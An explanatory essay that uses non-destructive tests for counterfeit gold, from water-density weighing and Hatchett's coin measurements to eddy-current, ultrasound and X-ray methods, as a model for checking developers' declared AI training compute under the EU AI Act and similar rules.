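# Physical tests for counterfeit gold as a model for verifying AI training compute and hardware

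## What a training-run claim says and what a physical test can check

Verifying AI training compute means checking, from outside, a developer's claims about how much computation went into training a model, which chips were used, and where. Several laws attach duties to models trained with more than a set amount of computation, and researchers have proposed similar international agreements. Developers supply the figures themselves. Some of the proposed checks are physical. An outsider would measure electricity, chips or signal delays and compare the readings with the developer's claims, much as a buyer weighs a gold coin before paying for it.

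Suppose a developer says it trained a model with 8 × 10^24 arithmetic operations, on 10,000 chips of a named type, in a named data centre, over 23 days, and that it did no other training run of that size in the same year. How could someone with no reason to trust the developer check this?

The operator is the party that makes a declaration about its own chips or training run, and the verifier is the outside party that checks it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) uses the computer-security terms "Prover" and "Verifier", and its Prover can be a company or a government. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), an early technical proposal for monitoring training, also assumes that the operator is a "covert adversary", which would gain by breaking the rule but will break it only if it can still appear compliant. Such an operator fills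 in the forms and lets the inspectors in whether or not it is cheating.

### The units of the claim

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication of numbers in the format computers use for fractions. Training compute is the total number of these operations in a training run. Nearly all of them take place on accelerators, specialised chips usually called GPUs. Shavit distinguishes data-centre accelerators from gaming cards by the speed of the links between chips, which matters because a large run keeps hundreds or thousands of chips working together for weeks or months.

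Training means using data to adjust a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Inference means running the finished model to produce outputs. The same accelerators can do both.

No accelerator works at its full rate all the time, because it has to wait for memory and for other chips. Utilisation is the share of the peak arithmetic rate that the work uses. An Nvidia H100 has a peak of roughly 10^15 operations per second in a common training format. At that rate, ten thousand of them could perform at most 2 × 10^25 operations in 23 days. At 40% utilisation they perform 8 × 10^24, the figure in the example. At 51% they pass 10^25, the threshold in European law. The legal result therefore depends on a percentage that the operator supplies, even when the chips, the building and the dates are the same.

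### Five statements in one declaration

The declaration in the example contains five statements, and any of them can be false while the others hold.

The first is the number of operations. An operator can understate it by underreporting utilisation or duration, or by leaving out part of the work. Leaving work out need not be dishonest. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission, found no standard method for counting operations across different kinds of model and training. They propose including all computation that contributes directly to updating the deployed model's parameters, with specific exclusions, and they expect new training methods to keep blurring the boundary. They estimate that the Chinese company DeepSeek spent about 20% of the compute for its R1 model on post-training, the tuning after the main run. An operator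 who left out a fifth could report 8 × 10^24 operations for a model that took 10^25. Instruments cannot settle such a disagreement, because both sides may accept every reading and still differ about which operations to count.

The next part of the claim is the type of work. If a rule limits training but not inference, an operator has a reason to describe training as inference. Some recent methods are hard to label even for an honest operator, because a model may generate its own training data, and generating data is inference.

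The type and number of chips limit how much the operator could have computed, so a false entry for either makes any calculation based on the hardware unreliable. Location determines whose law applies and whether an inspector can visit. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's 2025 brief *Verification of Frontier AI* lists the amount of compute, its split between training and inference, and its location among the properties that verifiers could check now or in the near future. It also warns that developers can evade location-based checks by renting data-centre capacity in another jurisdiction.

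The fifth statement, that there were no other runs, is a negative claim, and it is the hardest of the five to check.

Physical measurement reveals little about what a model is for. Shavit points out that training a model for social benefit requires the same hardware as training one for criminal misuse, and that the two differ at most in code and data. According to the UN board, tamper-detecting power meters and bandwidth monitors fitted to existing machines could attest to energy use and communication patterns, but not to internal information about the computation. A physical test can therefore provide evidence about how much computation was done, what kind, on what hardware and where, but checking whether the training data included exploit code requires another method.

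### Why the negative claim is the hard one

Harack, Trager and colleagues write in *Verification for International AI Governance* that a state can more easily show that it has an AI capability than that it lacks one. It can show that it has the capability by demonstrating it. To show that it lacks the capability, or that no team anywhere on its territory is doing a certain kind of work, it has to supply a lot of varied evidence, and the verifier may still doubt the claim.

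Their most useful remedy for compute is to account for how it is used. Computing power is finite, so if the verifier knows how many accelerators exist and can match most of their time to declared work, any undeclared work must fit into the remaining time. Shavit's scheme uses the same reasoning, ruling out a forbidden run partly by proving which runs took place.

How reassuring this is depends on the operator's total capacity, so an error margin quoted as a percentage means little until it is multiplied by that capacity. An operator with 100,000 of the chips described above, running at 40% utilisation, performs about 1.3 × 10^27 operations in a year. A verifier who accounts for 95% of that leaves 6 × 10^25 unexplained, enough for six runs at the European threshold. Accounting for 99% leaves 1.3 × 10^25, still enough for one. With 10,000 chips, the unexplained 1% would fall below the threshold.

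The count of existing chips may also be wrong. Harack and colleagues concede that secret chip production would make an account based on known chips misleading, though they add that money and skilled people committed to known production are not available for secret production. Shavit noted in 2023 that operators already held hundreds of thousands of accelerators without the security features the scheme needs, and that governments might be unable to locate many of them. The scheme could therefore reliably detect only training runs too large to carry out on those chips alone.

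According to Baker and colleagues, a verifier has to establish that declared work was as described and followed the rules, that nobody did undeclared work on known clusters, and that no hidden clusters exist. An operator who wants to cheat will pick the route with the lowest chance of detection, so the regime is about as strong as its weakest check. They acknowledge that this ignores an operator who spreads a violation thinly over several routes. An instrument installed at a site can therefore meet only part of the verifier's need. A power meter, for example, can help verify the work done in a declared building but can't help with undeclared buildings.

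### The rules that depend on the number

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" when its cumulative training computation exceeds 10^25 FLOP. This original rule was still in force in the text of 27 July 2026, according to the European Commission's *Article 51* page. The presumption places the model in the class with systemic risk, and its provider then has to evaluate it, mitigate the risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. Erben and colleagues recommended 10^26 because they thought the lower threshold catches too many older models that probably pose no such risk. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged an update and that the Commission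 had not committed to one.

The rule relies on self-reporting. According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition, or of learning that it will, and must include the information that demonstrates this. If the Commission learns of a model with systemic risk that it was not notified about, it can designate the model as one. The operator in the example, at 8 × 10^24, does not have to notify the Commission on the basis of compute. An operator who reached that figure by understating its compute would also send no notification for anyone to examine.

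Under Annex XI of the Act, as reproduced on the site *AI Act Documents*, the technical documentation would still have to give the computational resources used in training (the number of operations, for example), the training time and the "known or estimated" energy consumption. A provider who does not know the energy consumption may estimate it from information about the computational resources. The energy figure is then the operation count converted to other units, so agreement between the two would not help a verifier confirm either one.

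The European Commission has had enforcement powers under the AI Act since 2 August 2026. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* lists requests for information, access to models for evaluation, orders to reduce risk or withdraw a model, and fines of up to 3% of global annual turnover, and calls technical dialogue with providers the Commission's first tool of choice. The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, and has also opened a whistleblower channel. Stan (2026) reports the size of the model evaluation unit in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. These tools work on documents, employees and finished models, and the Commission's list does not mention metering a data centre.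 That omission could matter for models that never reach a customer, which may still fall under the Act, as Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*. Without a public product to examine, outsiders have fewer reasons to suspect that a training run took place.

American state law uses a threshold ten times higher. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, uses the same threshold. Under both laws, developers count the operations themselves. The threshold comes from President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required companies to report training runs above it to the federal government. That order, which President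 Trump revoked in January 2025, also relied on what companies reported.

Erben and colleagues suggest ways to test such reports. Providers could estimate their compute twice, once from the hardware and once from the size of the model and its data. Regulators could investigate models that perform unusually well for their declared compute, and cloud companies could identify their large customers. But they expect comprehensive verification to remain limited without new legal frameworks or international agreements. The UN board holds that self-reporting does not replace outside verification.

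### Four questions to ask of a test

Gold buyers have dealt with a similar problem for much longer. The seller states what a bar is made of, and the buyer wants to check this with a non-destructive test, one that leaves the bar intact. The buyer therefore measures an observable, a quantity such as weight or density, and infers the metal from it. This inference is reliable only if no cheaper material gives the same reading, and tungsten has nearly the density of gold. A substitute is anything a dishonest party offers in place of the genuine thing, such as tungsten in a gold bar or a weaker chip labeled as a stronger one. The same reasoning applies to AI training, but the comparison fails in at least two ways. A bar can be tested again later, whereas a finished training run leaves only logs, a trained model and an electricity bill. Verifying AI training can also require establishing that a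 developer has no undeclared chips or runs, while a gold buyer doesn't need to know whether the seller owns other bars.

Four questions follow for any proposed test of compute:

1. What does it measure? The answer is usually something other than the quantity in the declaration, such as joules in place of operations.
2. What substitute would give the same reading?
3. What would that substitute cost the operator, in money, lost speed or risk of exposure? A test that an operator can beat may still be worth having if beating it costs more than complying.
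4. Who controls the object and the instrument? Accelerators report their own power draw, clock speed and activity, for instance, but this on-chip telemetry passes through software that the operator runs.

The EU notification does badly on all four questions. It passes on a count without measuring anything. The operator could substitute a smaller count at no expense, though it would risk a fine or exposure by an employee. The operator also controls the accelerators, the logs and the form. A meter on the supply cable would at least measure something, but it would do little better on the fourth question if the operator's own staff installed and read it.

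## The density test for gold

A buyer who weighs a gold coin in water measures it on their own scales, whereas a form filled in by an AI operator gives a verifier no measurement of their own. The test measures density, which is mass divided by volume. The London Bullion Market Association (LBMA) gives the density of gold at room temperature as 19.32 grams per cubic centimetre, almost double that of silver, and most of the cheap metals a forger could use are less dense than silver. Newman Numismatic Portal's *Specific Gravity* dates the first such measurements of coins to Robert Boyle in 1675. LBMA's *Archimedes Principle at Work* shows an electronic balance from the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, that weighs a coin first in air and then in water.

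### Weighing in air and in water

Scales give a coin's mass directly. Its volume is harder to find, because the relief on the faces and the ridges on the edge make ruler measurements inexact. The buyer therefore weighs the dry coin, hangs it by a thread in a cup of water, clear of the sides and the bottom, and weighs it again. The second reading is lower, because the water pushes up on the coin with a force equal to the weight of the water it displaces:

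weight in water = weight in air − water density × volume

Solving for the volume gives

volume = (weight in air − weight in water) / water density

and dividing the weight in air by this volume gives

density = water density × weight in air / (weight in air − weight in water)

Water has a density close to 1 gram per millilitre, so the weight lost in grams nearly equals the volume in millilitres.

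A pure gold coin of one troy ounce (31.103 g) has a density of 19.32 g/ml, so it displaces 1.61 ml of water and weighs about 29.49 g when submerged. A gilded copper coin of the same weight displaces 3.47 ml and weighs about 27.63 g. Good kitchen scales would show the difference of almost 1.9 g. The test would also expose fakes as crude as the gilded copper bars of the Chinese jeweller Wuhan Kingold. A buyer would hardly need water to detect the copper coin, since at the same weight and diameter it would be more than twice as thick as the gold one.

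Tungsten is a much better substitute. Its density is about 19.25, so a one-ounce tungsten coin with a negligible layer of gold displaces 1.616 ml, while the gold coin displaces 1.610 ml. Under water, the tungsten coin weighs 5.9 mg less than the genuine one. That figure assumes a density of 19.32 for gold, but published values range from 19.28 to 19.32. At 19.28, the difference is only 2.5 mg. Replacing only half the gold with tungsten halves the difference.

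### The gap and the error

If the buyer's measurement of the weight lost in water is off by 10 mg, or 0.6% of 1.61 g, the calculated density shifts by the same percentage, or 0.12 g/cm³. An error of 1 mg shifts it by 0.012 g/cm³. The densities of gold and tungsten differ by between 0.03 and 0.07 g/cm³, so the buyer can detect the difference with a 1 mg error but not with a 10 mg error.

The chance of catching a fake follows from the ratio of two quantities. The gap is the difference between the readings that the genuine article and the substitute would give on perfect scales. The error is the typical scatter of real readings, measured as a standard deviation. If the scatter follows a bell curve, a buyer who rejects every coin that loses more than 1.645 errors above the expected amount will reject 5% of genuine coins. With a substitute, the whole curve moves by the size of the gap. The share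 of substitutes that the buyer rejects is then

detection = Φ(gap / error − 1.645)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. For the one-ounce coin this gives:

| Substitute | Gap | Detection with 10 mg error | Detection with 1 mg error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tungsten, if gold is 19.28 | 2.5 mg | 8% | 81% |
| Tungsten, if gold is 19.32 | 5.9 mg | 14% | over 99.9% |
| Gilded copper | about 1,860 mg | practically 100% | practically 100% |

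Rejecting one coin in twenty at random would work almost as well as testing with the 10 mg balance. A dealer who used the balance to test 1,000 coins, ten of them tungsten, could expect to reject about fifty genuine coins and one or two fakes.

With a 1 mg balance, the problem is instead that the two published densities of gold imply readings 3.3 mg apart for a one-ounce coin, which is more than the smaller gap in the table. A buyer who assumed a density of 19.32 when the coins were 19.28 would reject about 95% of the genuine ones. The buyer can avoid this by weighing a coin of known origin and the same type on the same balance and comparing the two readings, rather than relying on a published density.

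Errors of 1 mg or more are easy to make. A collector's account, *Lies, damned lies, and Specific Gravities*, reports that the reading for a suspended coin can drift by 0.02 before it settles, which is 20 mg if the scale reads in grams. Mercer (1992), a researcher at the Gemological Institute of America, notes that air bubbles also cause errors. A single bubble two millimetres across lifts the coin by about 4 mg, enough to make real gold look like tungsten. Gaspar (1998), in *Specific Gravity*, warns that a temperature change of a few degrees alters the density of water enough to move the result by more than 0.01, and that the water's surface tension adds a systematic error. Air also holds the coin up slightly, and because the simple formula ignores this, its result for gold is about 0.02 too high.

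A careful laboratory can control all of these. *On the Specific Gravity of Alloys*, a paper in the Royal Society's *Philosophical Transactions*, reports that the supporting wire sometimes dipped 10 millimetres deeper or shallower into the water, which changed the reading by only about 0.06 mg. Averaging repeated readings from a poor balance is less effective. It reduces random scatter in proportion to the square root of the number of readings, so getting from 10 mg to 1 mg takes a hundred weighings. It also doesn't remove an error that is the same every time, such as one caused by a wrong water temperature.

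The rule holds for any test that compares a reading with an expected value. For a power meter at a data centre, the gap would be the extra electricity that undeclared work consumes. The error would include both the meter's inaccuracy and the ordinary variation in what declared work consumes. This variation is easy to forget, and with gold the equivalent variation can be much larger than the measurement error.

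### One density, many alloys

Most gold coins and nearly all gold jewellery contain other metals, which make the gold harder. Purity is measured in carats, or twenty-fourths by weight, so 22-carat gold is 91.7% gold. If the metals keep their own volumes when they mix (ideal mixing), the density of an alloy of gold with one other metal follows from

1 / density = gold share / gold density + other share / other density

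where the shares are by weight. With copper at 8.96, a 22-carat alloy comes to 17.6 g/cm³. With silver at 10.49, an alloy reaches the same density when it is only about 88.5% gold, or 21.2 carats. Someone who sells the silver alloy as 22-carat gold keeps back about 3% of the coin's weight in gold, and the water test gives the expected answer.

The ambiguity grows as the gold content falls. A density of 13 means about 14 carats if the other metal is copper but only 7.5 if it is lead, according to Indium Corporation's *A precise equation relating karats of gold to density in gold alloys*. With three metals, many different mixtures have the same density. *The Density of Gold-Silver-Copper Alloys and its Calculation from the Chemical Composition* (Kraut and Stern, 2000) shows these mixtures as lines of equal density on a triangular chart of all combinations of gold, silver and copper. Density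 can therefore rule out a claimed composition, but it can confirm one only if the buyer already knows which metals are present.

An honest tester can also get the arithmetic wrong. Mercer weighed ten gold alloys of known composition in water and concluded that the test understated the gold content of eight, making density the least suitable of the study's four methods. Mercer calculated that the 14-carat yellow sample should have a density near 14.9, but it measured 13.0. The expected figure came from multiplying each metal's share by its density and adding the products. That is wrong for shares by weight, which have to be converted to volumes before adding. Adding volumes gives almost exactly 13.0 for 14-carat gold with copper, which agrees with the Indium Corporation's figure. At least for this sample, the error was probably in the expected density rather than the weighing.

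Pure gold is harder for a forger to match than 22-carat gold. Tungsten is slightly less dense than pure gold, and only a metal denser than gold, such as platinum or rhenium, can make up the difference. A 22-carat coin is much less dense than tungsten, so a forger can add copper to tungsten until the average density is right. Under ideal mixing, 92% tungsten and 8% copper by mass gives 17.6 g/cm³. The metals need not be blended, since a tungsten core in a copper sleeve has the same average density. Such a forgery can match the real coin's density exactly, so a more precise balance would not detect it.

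### Hatchett's genuine coins

Genuine 22-carat gold varies in density. The chemist Charles Hatchett learned this while studying gold alloys, with advice from Henry Cavendish, for a Privy Council committee worried about wear in the British coinage. *Experiments and Observations on the Various Alloys, on the Specific Gravity* (1803) describes his balance, which responded to a two-hundredth of a grain, about a third of a milligram. He usually weighed one or two troy ounces of metal, so the balance was good enough to tell a one-ounce tungsten coin from a gold one, and his difficulties came from the metal instead.

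Hatchett made ingots of standard 22-carat gold, with the same gold content but different added metals. The density was 17.927 with silver, 17.344 with equal parts of silver and copper, and 17.157 with copper alone. The copper figure is lower than it would be if the volumes of the two metals simply added up, and Hatchett concluded that gold and copper expand when they combine. He probably overstated the effect. The equation that Kraut and Stern fitted to later measurements gives about 17.5 for this alloy, close to the 17.486 that the French scientist Brisson had published and Hatchett disputed. Hatchett cut his ingots open to look for cavities, which would have lowered the density, but he may have missed small ones.

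Casting also affected density. Hatchett took one bar of gold and copper, mixed so thoroughly that chemical assays of its two ends agreed, and found a density of 17.035 at the top and 17.364 at the bottom. He thought this was due to the weight of the molten metal pressing on the lower end. Rolling raised the density of gold and heating lowered it. He also rubbed nearly pure gold pieces against each other in a machine for some 200,000 turns, and their density fell from 19.277 to 19.171. He thought the heat of friction was the cause, though he may have been wrong. The change is larger than the difference in density between gold and tungsten.

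He then weighed eighteen English gold coins, struck between 1681 and 1802. Their densities ran from 16.894 to 17.848, although official assays he quotes had found the average gold content of each reign's coins since Charles II to be within about 0.5% of the standard. The standard deviation of the densities is 0.24, which corresponds to 24 mg of apparent weight on a one-ounce coin, so the buyer would face an error of that size even with perfect scales. A minimum density that passed 95% of such coins would be near 17.2, so a 21-carat coin alloyed only with silver, at about 17.5, would usually pass, while a 20-carat coin alloyed with copper, at about 16.2, would fail.

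Hatchett considered it improper to judge a country's coinage by weighing a few pieces. Brisson had weighed a single guinea, found it slightly less dense than French gold coin, and announced that French coin in general was denser. Modern coins made by one mint with a fixed recipe and a controlled process should vary much less in density than Hatchett's coins from six reigns did. A buyer can therefore set a tighter limit when the type of coin is known, but not when the pieces are mixed or unfamiliar.

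### The coins filled with platinum

In 1860 the US Treasury learned of a counterfeit ten-dollar gold piece that kept both faces of a genuine coin. The coin magazine CoinWeek has reconstructed the case from letters in the government archives. John Torrey, the assayer at the New York Assay Office, obtained the piece and described it as having "the proper weight and size". He thought the forger had sawn a genuine coin through the edge, removed much of the gold on a lathe, inserted a platinum disc, covered the cut with a narrow hoop of gold, and joined everything with silver solder. Torrey paid five dollars for the piece, about what he thought the metal was worth, so roughly half the gold was gone. He believed that many more were in circulation and that almost every bank in New York would accept one without hesitation.

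Platinum was then much cheaper than gold and dense enough to replace it in a coin. Pure platinum has a density of 21.45, higher than gold's, but impurities made the native metal less dense, and the sample Hatchett had used half a century earlier measured only 18.717. American gold coins were 90% gold and had a density a little over 17, so the forger started with a core that was too dense and could correct it with solder or a lighter metal. The inserted discs were "pure or alloyed", according to the Mint Director's annual report for 1878, reproduced in the U.S. Mint's *Precautions Against Counterfeiting*. Density is weight divided by volume, so a coin with the right weight and volume also has the right density. Torrey would have learned little from weighing his coin in water that he did not already know from his scales and calipers.

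A test for the joint did work. Torrey put suspect coins in nitric acid, which attacked the silver solder within minutes or seconds, raised bubbles and a green stain along the seam, and finally separated the parts. The acid did not damage genuine gold coins, so he could test a batch at once. In the terms used for compute, the test was destructive only for a dishonest operator. It was of little use in a shop, however, because the person who passed the coin would have left before anyone could fetch the acid.

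In the ring test, shopkeepers and bank clerks dropped a coin on a marble counter and listened, since a solid struck coin rings and one soldered together from parts makes a dull thud. CoinWeek calls this the most reliable test readily available at the time, but notes that some genuine coins fail it because of flaws or damage. Torrey's letter gives some reason to doubt that the test was reliable. He wrote that he could identify the counterfeits only by seeing the seam or using acid, and he expected them to fool the banks, even though clerks could easily have rung them. The ring test probably caught poorly joined counterfeits more often than well-joined ones.

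Both tests relied on something the forger had not matched. Weight, size and density are properties of the whole coin, and a mixture of materials can reproduce all three. To pass both tests, the forger would have had to make a better joint, which is a different and harder job. Modern dealers take the same approach when they use conductivity, ultrasound or X-ray tests as well as scales.

### Replies that did not need a better measurement

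James Ross Snowden, the Director of the Mint, wrote that making gold coins thinner was the only way to prevent the fraud, and the Philadelphia Mint tried it in 1860 with a wide, slightly concave five-dollar piece. PCGS's *1860 $5 J-271 (Proof)*, a catalogue entry for one of the trial pieces, gives it the diameter of a ten-dollar coin. A coin like this has so little metal between its faces that a forger can hardly saw it apart, and would gain less gold for the same labour. Snowden's proposal would have deterred forgers without making any of the tests stronger.

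The Mint never adopted the design. Gold disappeared from circulation in 1861, and the work lapsed until 1878, when the country was about to start using gold coin again and the Mint prepared new thin patterns. In his 1878 report, the Director still called filling the "worst danger" that counterfeiters posed to the gold coinage, which is hard to reconcile with CoinWeek's claim that filled coins quietly vanished from official thinking. He added that the harm so far had been very limited because filling coins was slow and needed first-class craftsmen, which may explain why nobody had hurried. CoinWeek estimates that a good machinist could have made five to ten filled coins a day and gained $25 to $50, when a mechanic at the Philadelphia Mint earned $3, so the craftsmen had a motive if they could get the metal.

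Edward Pratt, the Assistant Treasurer in Boston, suggested watching who bought platinum. In September 1860 he wrote to the Treasury Secretary that almost nobody in the United States bought manufactured platinum except dentists and chemists, who bought very little. The professor of chemistry at Harvard used 10 or 12 ounces a year, and a leading Boston dentist used between six and nine. A ten-dollar coin weighed a little over half an ounce, so replacing half of it took roughly a quarter of an ounce of platinum. A forger making five coins a day would have used up the professor's annual supply in about nine working days. Detectives could notice such a large buyer without examining any coins. Melting down platinum crucibles would not have solved the forger's supply problem, CoinWeek adds, because finished platinum goods cost more than their weight in gold.

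Pratt's idea of watching platinum purchases depended on the market in 1860. Forgers could not do without the metal, and a large order was suspicious because honest demand was tiny and most platinum goods came from abroad. Watching purchases works less well for AI, because an operator doing undeclared work needs the same ordinary accelerators that its honest competitors buy in great numbers. A verifier can use the size of an accelerator order only to judge how much work to ask about.

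India is now considering a close copy of Pratt's scheme. Patrika's *Rhenium in Gold* (2026) reported on 1 December that the Bureau of Indian Standards had asked the trade directorate to have records kept of who buys, stocks, sells, moves and uses rhenium, an industrial metal, because it suspects that forgers are mixing it into gold jewellery. The proposal may also restrict imports to registered companies. Rhenium, at about 21 g/cm³, is denser than gold, so it can offset the low density of extra copper. Assuming ideal mixing, a 20-carat alloy with about 8% rhenium and 9% copper has the same density as 22-carat gold alloyed with copper. In one case Patrika describes, jewellery with a 22-carat hallmark was nearer 20. Three days later, Katiyar (2026) reported in the Hindi newspaper *Jagran* that the bureau was adding rhenium and tungsten to the list of metals that its standard bars from gold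 alloys, and that consultation on the amendment was still open.

Nobody knows how common the practice is. *Consumers Urged To Stay Alert Against Suspected Gold Adulteration* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) quotes the chairman of a national jewellery trade council as saying that the council has received no formal complaints and that the suspected prevalence is negligible. The lack of complaints is weak evidence, because a buyer whose jewellery carries a valid hallmark has no reason to complain until someone melts it. Craftsmen in Indore came across the rhenium by melting jewellery.

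## Tests added after forgers matched density

According to LBMA's *Physical Market Guidelines*, the only accurate way to determine a gold bar's purity is to cut out a representative sample and assay it, which destroys the bar. Dealers and vaults therefore rely on non-destructive tests. Because tungsten is nearly as dense as gold, they now measure electrical conductivity, the speed of sound and the response to a magnet in addition to density, since the two metals differ more in these properties. They also use X-rays to identify the elements at the surface.

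### Electrical conductivity

LBMA's *Sigmascope Eddy Current Tester* describes an instrument that the Bundesbank uses on coins. The instrument's probe contains a coil. An alternating current in the coil creates a changing magnetic field, which drives small loops of current, called eddy currents, in the metal under the probe. The eddy currents alter the field. The probe picks up the change, and the instrument converts it into a conductivity reading.

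*Non-Destructive Testing of .99 > purity metals via multiple complementary testing procedures*, by the Singapore vault company The Safe House, lists the electrical conductivity of several metals. Gold's is 44.7 megasiemens per metre (MS/m) and tungsten's is 18.5. The difference is nearly 60% of gold's value, compared with about 0.3% for density. A meter with an error of 1% can therefore easily separate the two metals under the gap-to-error rule.

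Eddy currents weaken with depth, so a thick enough layer of gold can hide what lies below. Engineers describe the reach of the test by the depth at which the currents have fallen to 37% of their strength at the surface. The engineering institute TWI calculates it from the frequency in hertz and the conductivity in MS/m:

depth in mm = 500 / √(frequency × conductivity × relative permeability)

Relative permeability describes how strongly a material responds to magnetism, and for gold it is practically 1. At 60,000 Hz, a common setting, the depth in gold is 0.3 mm. *SigmaCheck 2 Eddy Current Conductivity Meter & the Gold Bullion Test!*, published by the meter's manufacturer, ETher NDE, gives the same figure and adds that the gold on the forged bars it discusses was no more than 0.2 mm thick. If a forger used a thicker layer, the tester could lower the frequency. At 100 Hz the depth is about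 7.5 mm.

Helmut Fischer's *SIGMASCOPE® GOLD B and GOLD C* lists frequencies of 100 to 1,000 Hz for its bar tester and 15,000 to 120,000 Hz for its coin tester. The company says the bar tester can test bars up to 17 mm thick if the user measures from both sides. The centre of a 17 mm bar is 8.5 mm below the surface, where the currents at 100 Hz still have about a third of their surface strength. The Safe House considers the method best suited to bars of 1 kg or less.

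Small impurities also change the conductivity reading. *A new addition to testing* (2013), by the Singapore dealer Silver Bullion, lists pure gold at 45 MS/m and the ducat, a gold coin containing 1.6% copper, at 25.3 MS/m. A forger who dilutes pure gold even slightly therefore risks discovery. The same sensitivity makes alloyed coins harder to test, because the tester has to know the genuine coin's composition. The Safe House finds the method less reliable below 99.5% purity.

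### Ultrasound and ringing

An ultrasound instrument sends a short pulse of sound into one face of a bar and times the echo from the opposite face. Sound travels through gold at 3,240 metres per second and through tungsten at 5,220. In a bar 10 mm thick, the echo returns after 6.2 microseconds if the bar is gold and 3.8 if it is tungsten. An instrument set for gold would therefore show the tungsten bar as 6.2 mm thick, while calipers would show 10 mm.

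Many forgers leave the outside of the bar genuine and put tungsten inside. *Raising the Bar for Gold Bullion Testing*, from the manufacturer Evident, describes how testers look for this. They set an ultrasonic instrument on a bar they know to be good, then watch for echoes that arrive before the one from the back wall. The strength of such an echo depends on the density and sound speed of the two materials. A clean boundary between gold and tungsten reflects about 23% of the pulse's amplitude, while a boundary between gold and air reflects nearly all of it.

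Harmless air pockets can therefore look worse than tungsten. *Seeing Inside the Bar*, by Amanda Hefer of Rand Refinery in South Africa, reports that after she and her colleagues began scanning finished bars, the refinery and its customers' vaults rejected a number of them. The refinery cut several open and found microscopic air pockets, often near the surface, that did not affect the bars' purity or weight. The Safe House similarly had a porous piece of 99.99% gold that failed the test even though none of the metal was missing.

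Rand Refinery also put foreign materials into bars on purpose. The scans revealed fragments of slag and crucible but missed silver and copper, which dissolved in the gold. Ultrasound is therefore good at finding a separate insert but poor at finding diluted gold, which a conductivity meter detects easily. Hefer considered the results of the simulated fraud trials too sensitive to publish, so outsiders cannot judge how well the scanner performs against a skilled forger.

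Ultrasound can pass through bars too thick for eddy currents to penetrate, but the probe needs good contact with the metal. In CoinsWeekly's *How to Tell Cheap Tungsten from Precious Gold*, the coin tester Peter Zgorzynski writes that the method generally works only on bars, which have smooth faces, and only without packaging.

A modern version of the shopkeeper's ring test uses a microphone to record the note a coin makes when tapped. The note's frequency rises with the coin's thickness, falls with the square of its radius, and is proportional to the speed of a certain kind of sound wave in a thin plate of the metal. Dong and Liu (2026), in *An Absolute Acoustic Readout of Plate Wave Speed for Bullion Authentication*, calculate this speed as 2,240 metres per second for gold and 4,810 for tungsten, so a tungsten coin should ring at more than twice the frequency of a gold coin of the same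 size. Existing phone apps compare the note with recordings of the same type of coin, so they are of little use for a type without a recording. Dong and Liu instead calculate the speed from the coin's frequency, diameter and volume, and they find the volume by weighing the coin in water. For six copper pieces, their method gave a stiffness within the accepted range for copper, but they did not test any gold.

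### Magnets and X-rays

A magnet weakly repels gold and weakly attracts tungsten. Gold's magnetic susceptibility is −2.8 and tungsten's is +6.8, in units of 10⁻⁵. The Safe House measures the slight push or pull with a strong magnet and a scale. The test works without contact and costs little. Its main weakness is that magnets also repel copper (−1.0) and silver (−2.6), so it helps much more against tungsten than against gilded copper.

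The scale matters in a magnet test because a magnet held in the hand pulls on tungsten too weakly for anyone to notice. LBMA's *Detection of Fake 20 mark Kaiser Wilhelm Coins* recommends using a magnet to detect tungsten. Dong and Liu write that magnet tests reveal nothing about a core without iron, but they are probably thinking of a hand-held magnet, which sticks to steel.

X-ray fluorescence is the only one of these tests that identifies elements. The instrument directs X-rays at the metal, and the atoms emit X-rays at energies that differ from element to element. Gold absorbs X-rays so strongly that the reading covers only a thin surface layer, 8 to 10 micrometres deep according to CoinsWeekly and about 15 according to The Safe House. Dirt on the surface can also distort the result. In one of The Safe House's tests, tiny amounts of iron on the surface made spots on a piece of gold read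 98.7%, but an assay then confirmed 99.9%.

The deeper a test reaches, the more gold a forger must use to beat it. Xetra-Gold's *Twelve ways to check the authenticity of gold* lists the Vienna Philharmonic, a one-ounce coin, as 37 mm across and 2 mm thick. Covering a fake of that size with 10 micrometres of gold takes about half a gram, or 1.5% of the gold in the real coin. A layer of 0.3 mm, the depth of the eddy-current test at 60,000 Hz, takes about 14 grams, or 44%. Even that layer would not beat the test, because the currents still reach the core at more than a third of their surface strength.

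### When a second test helps

The table compares gold with three possible substitutes. The platinum figures are general handbook values, and handbooks disagree about the speed of sound in platinum. The other figures come from The Safe House.

| Metal | Density (g/cm³) | Conductivity (MS/m) | Speed of sound (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 19.30 | 44.7 | 3,240 |
| Tungsten | 19.25 | 18.5 | 5,220 |
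| Copper | 8.94 | 59.1 | 4,760 |
| Platinum | 21.45 | 9.4 | about 3,300–4,000 |

Tungsten matches gold only in density. Platinum may come close to gold in sound speed, but a conductivity test would reveal it. Copper conducts too well, though a forger can correct that by adding a small amount of another metal. This is presumably why Dong and Liu consider conductivity easier to match than elasticity.

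Matching density and conductivity together is much harder. A forger who adds copper to tungsten to raise its conductivity also lowers its density. Even if the two metals lie side by side in strips, the arrangement that conducts best, the piece has to be about 65% copper by volume to conduct as well as gold, and its density is then only 12.6. Silver Bullion, a dealer advertising its own tests, claims that no alloy can match both. The claim is sweeping, but the figures for these metals support it.

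A second test adds nothing if every forgery that passes the first will also pass the second. For example, a density test would have added nothing to Torrey's scales and calipers, which already measured weight and dimensions.

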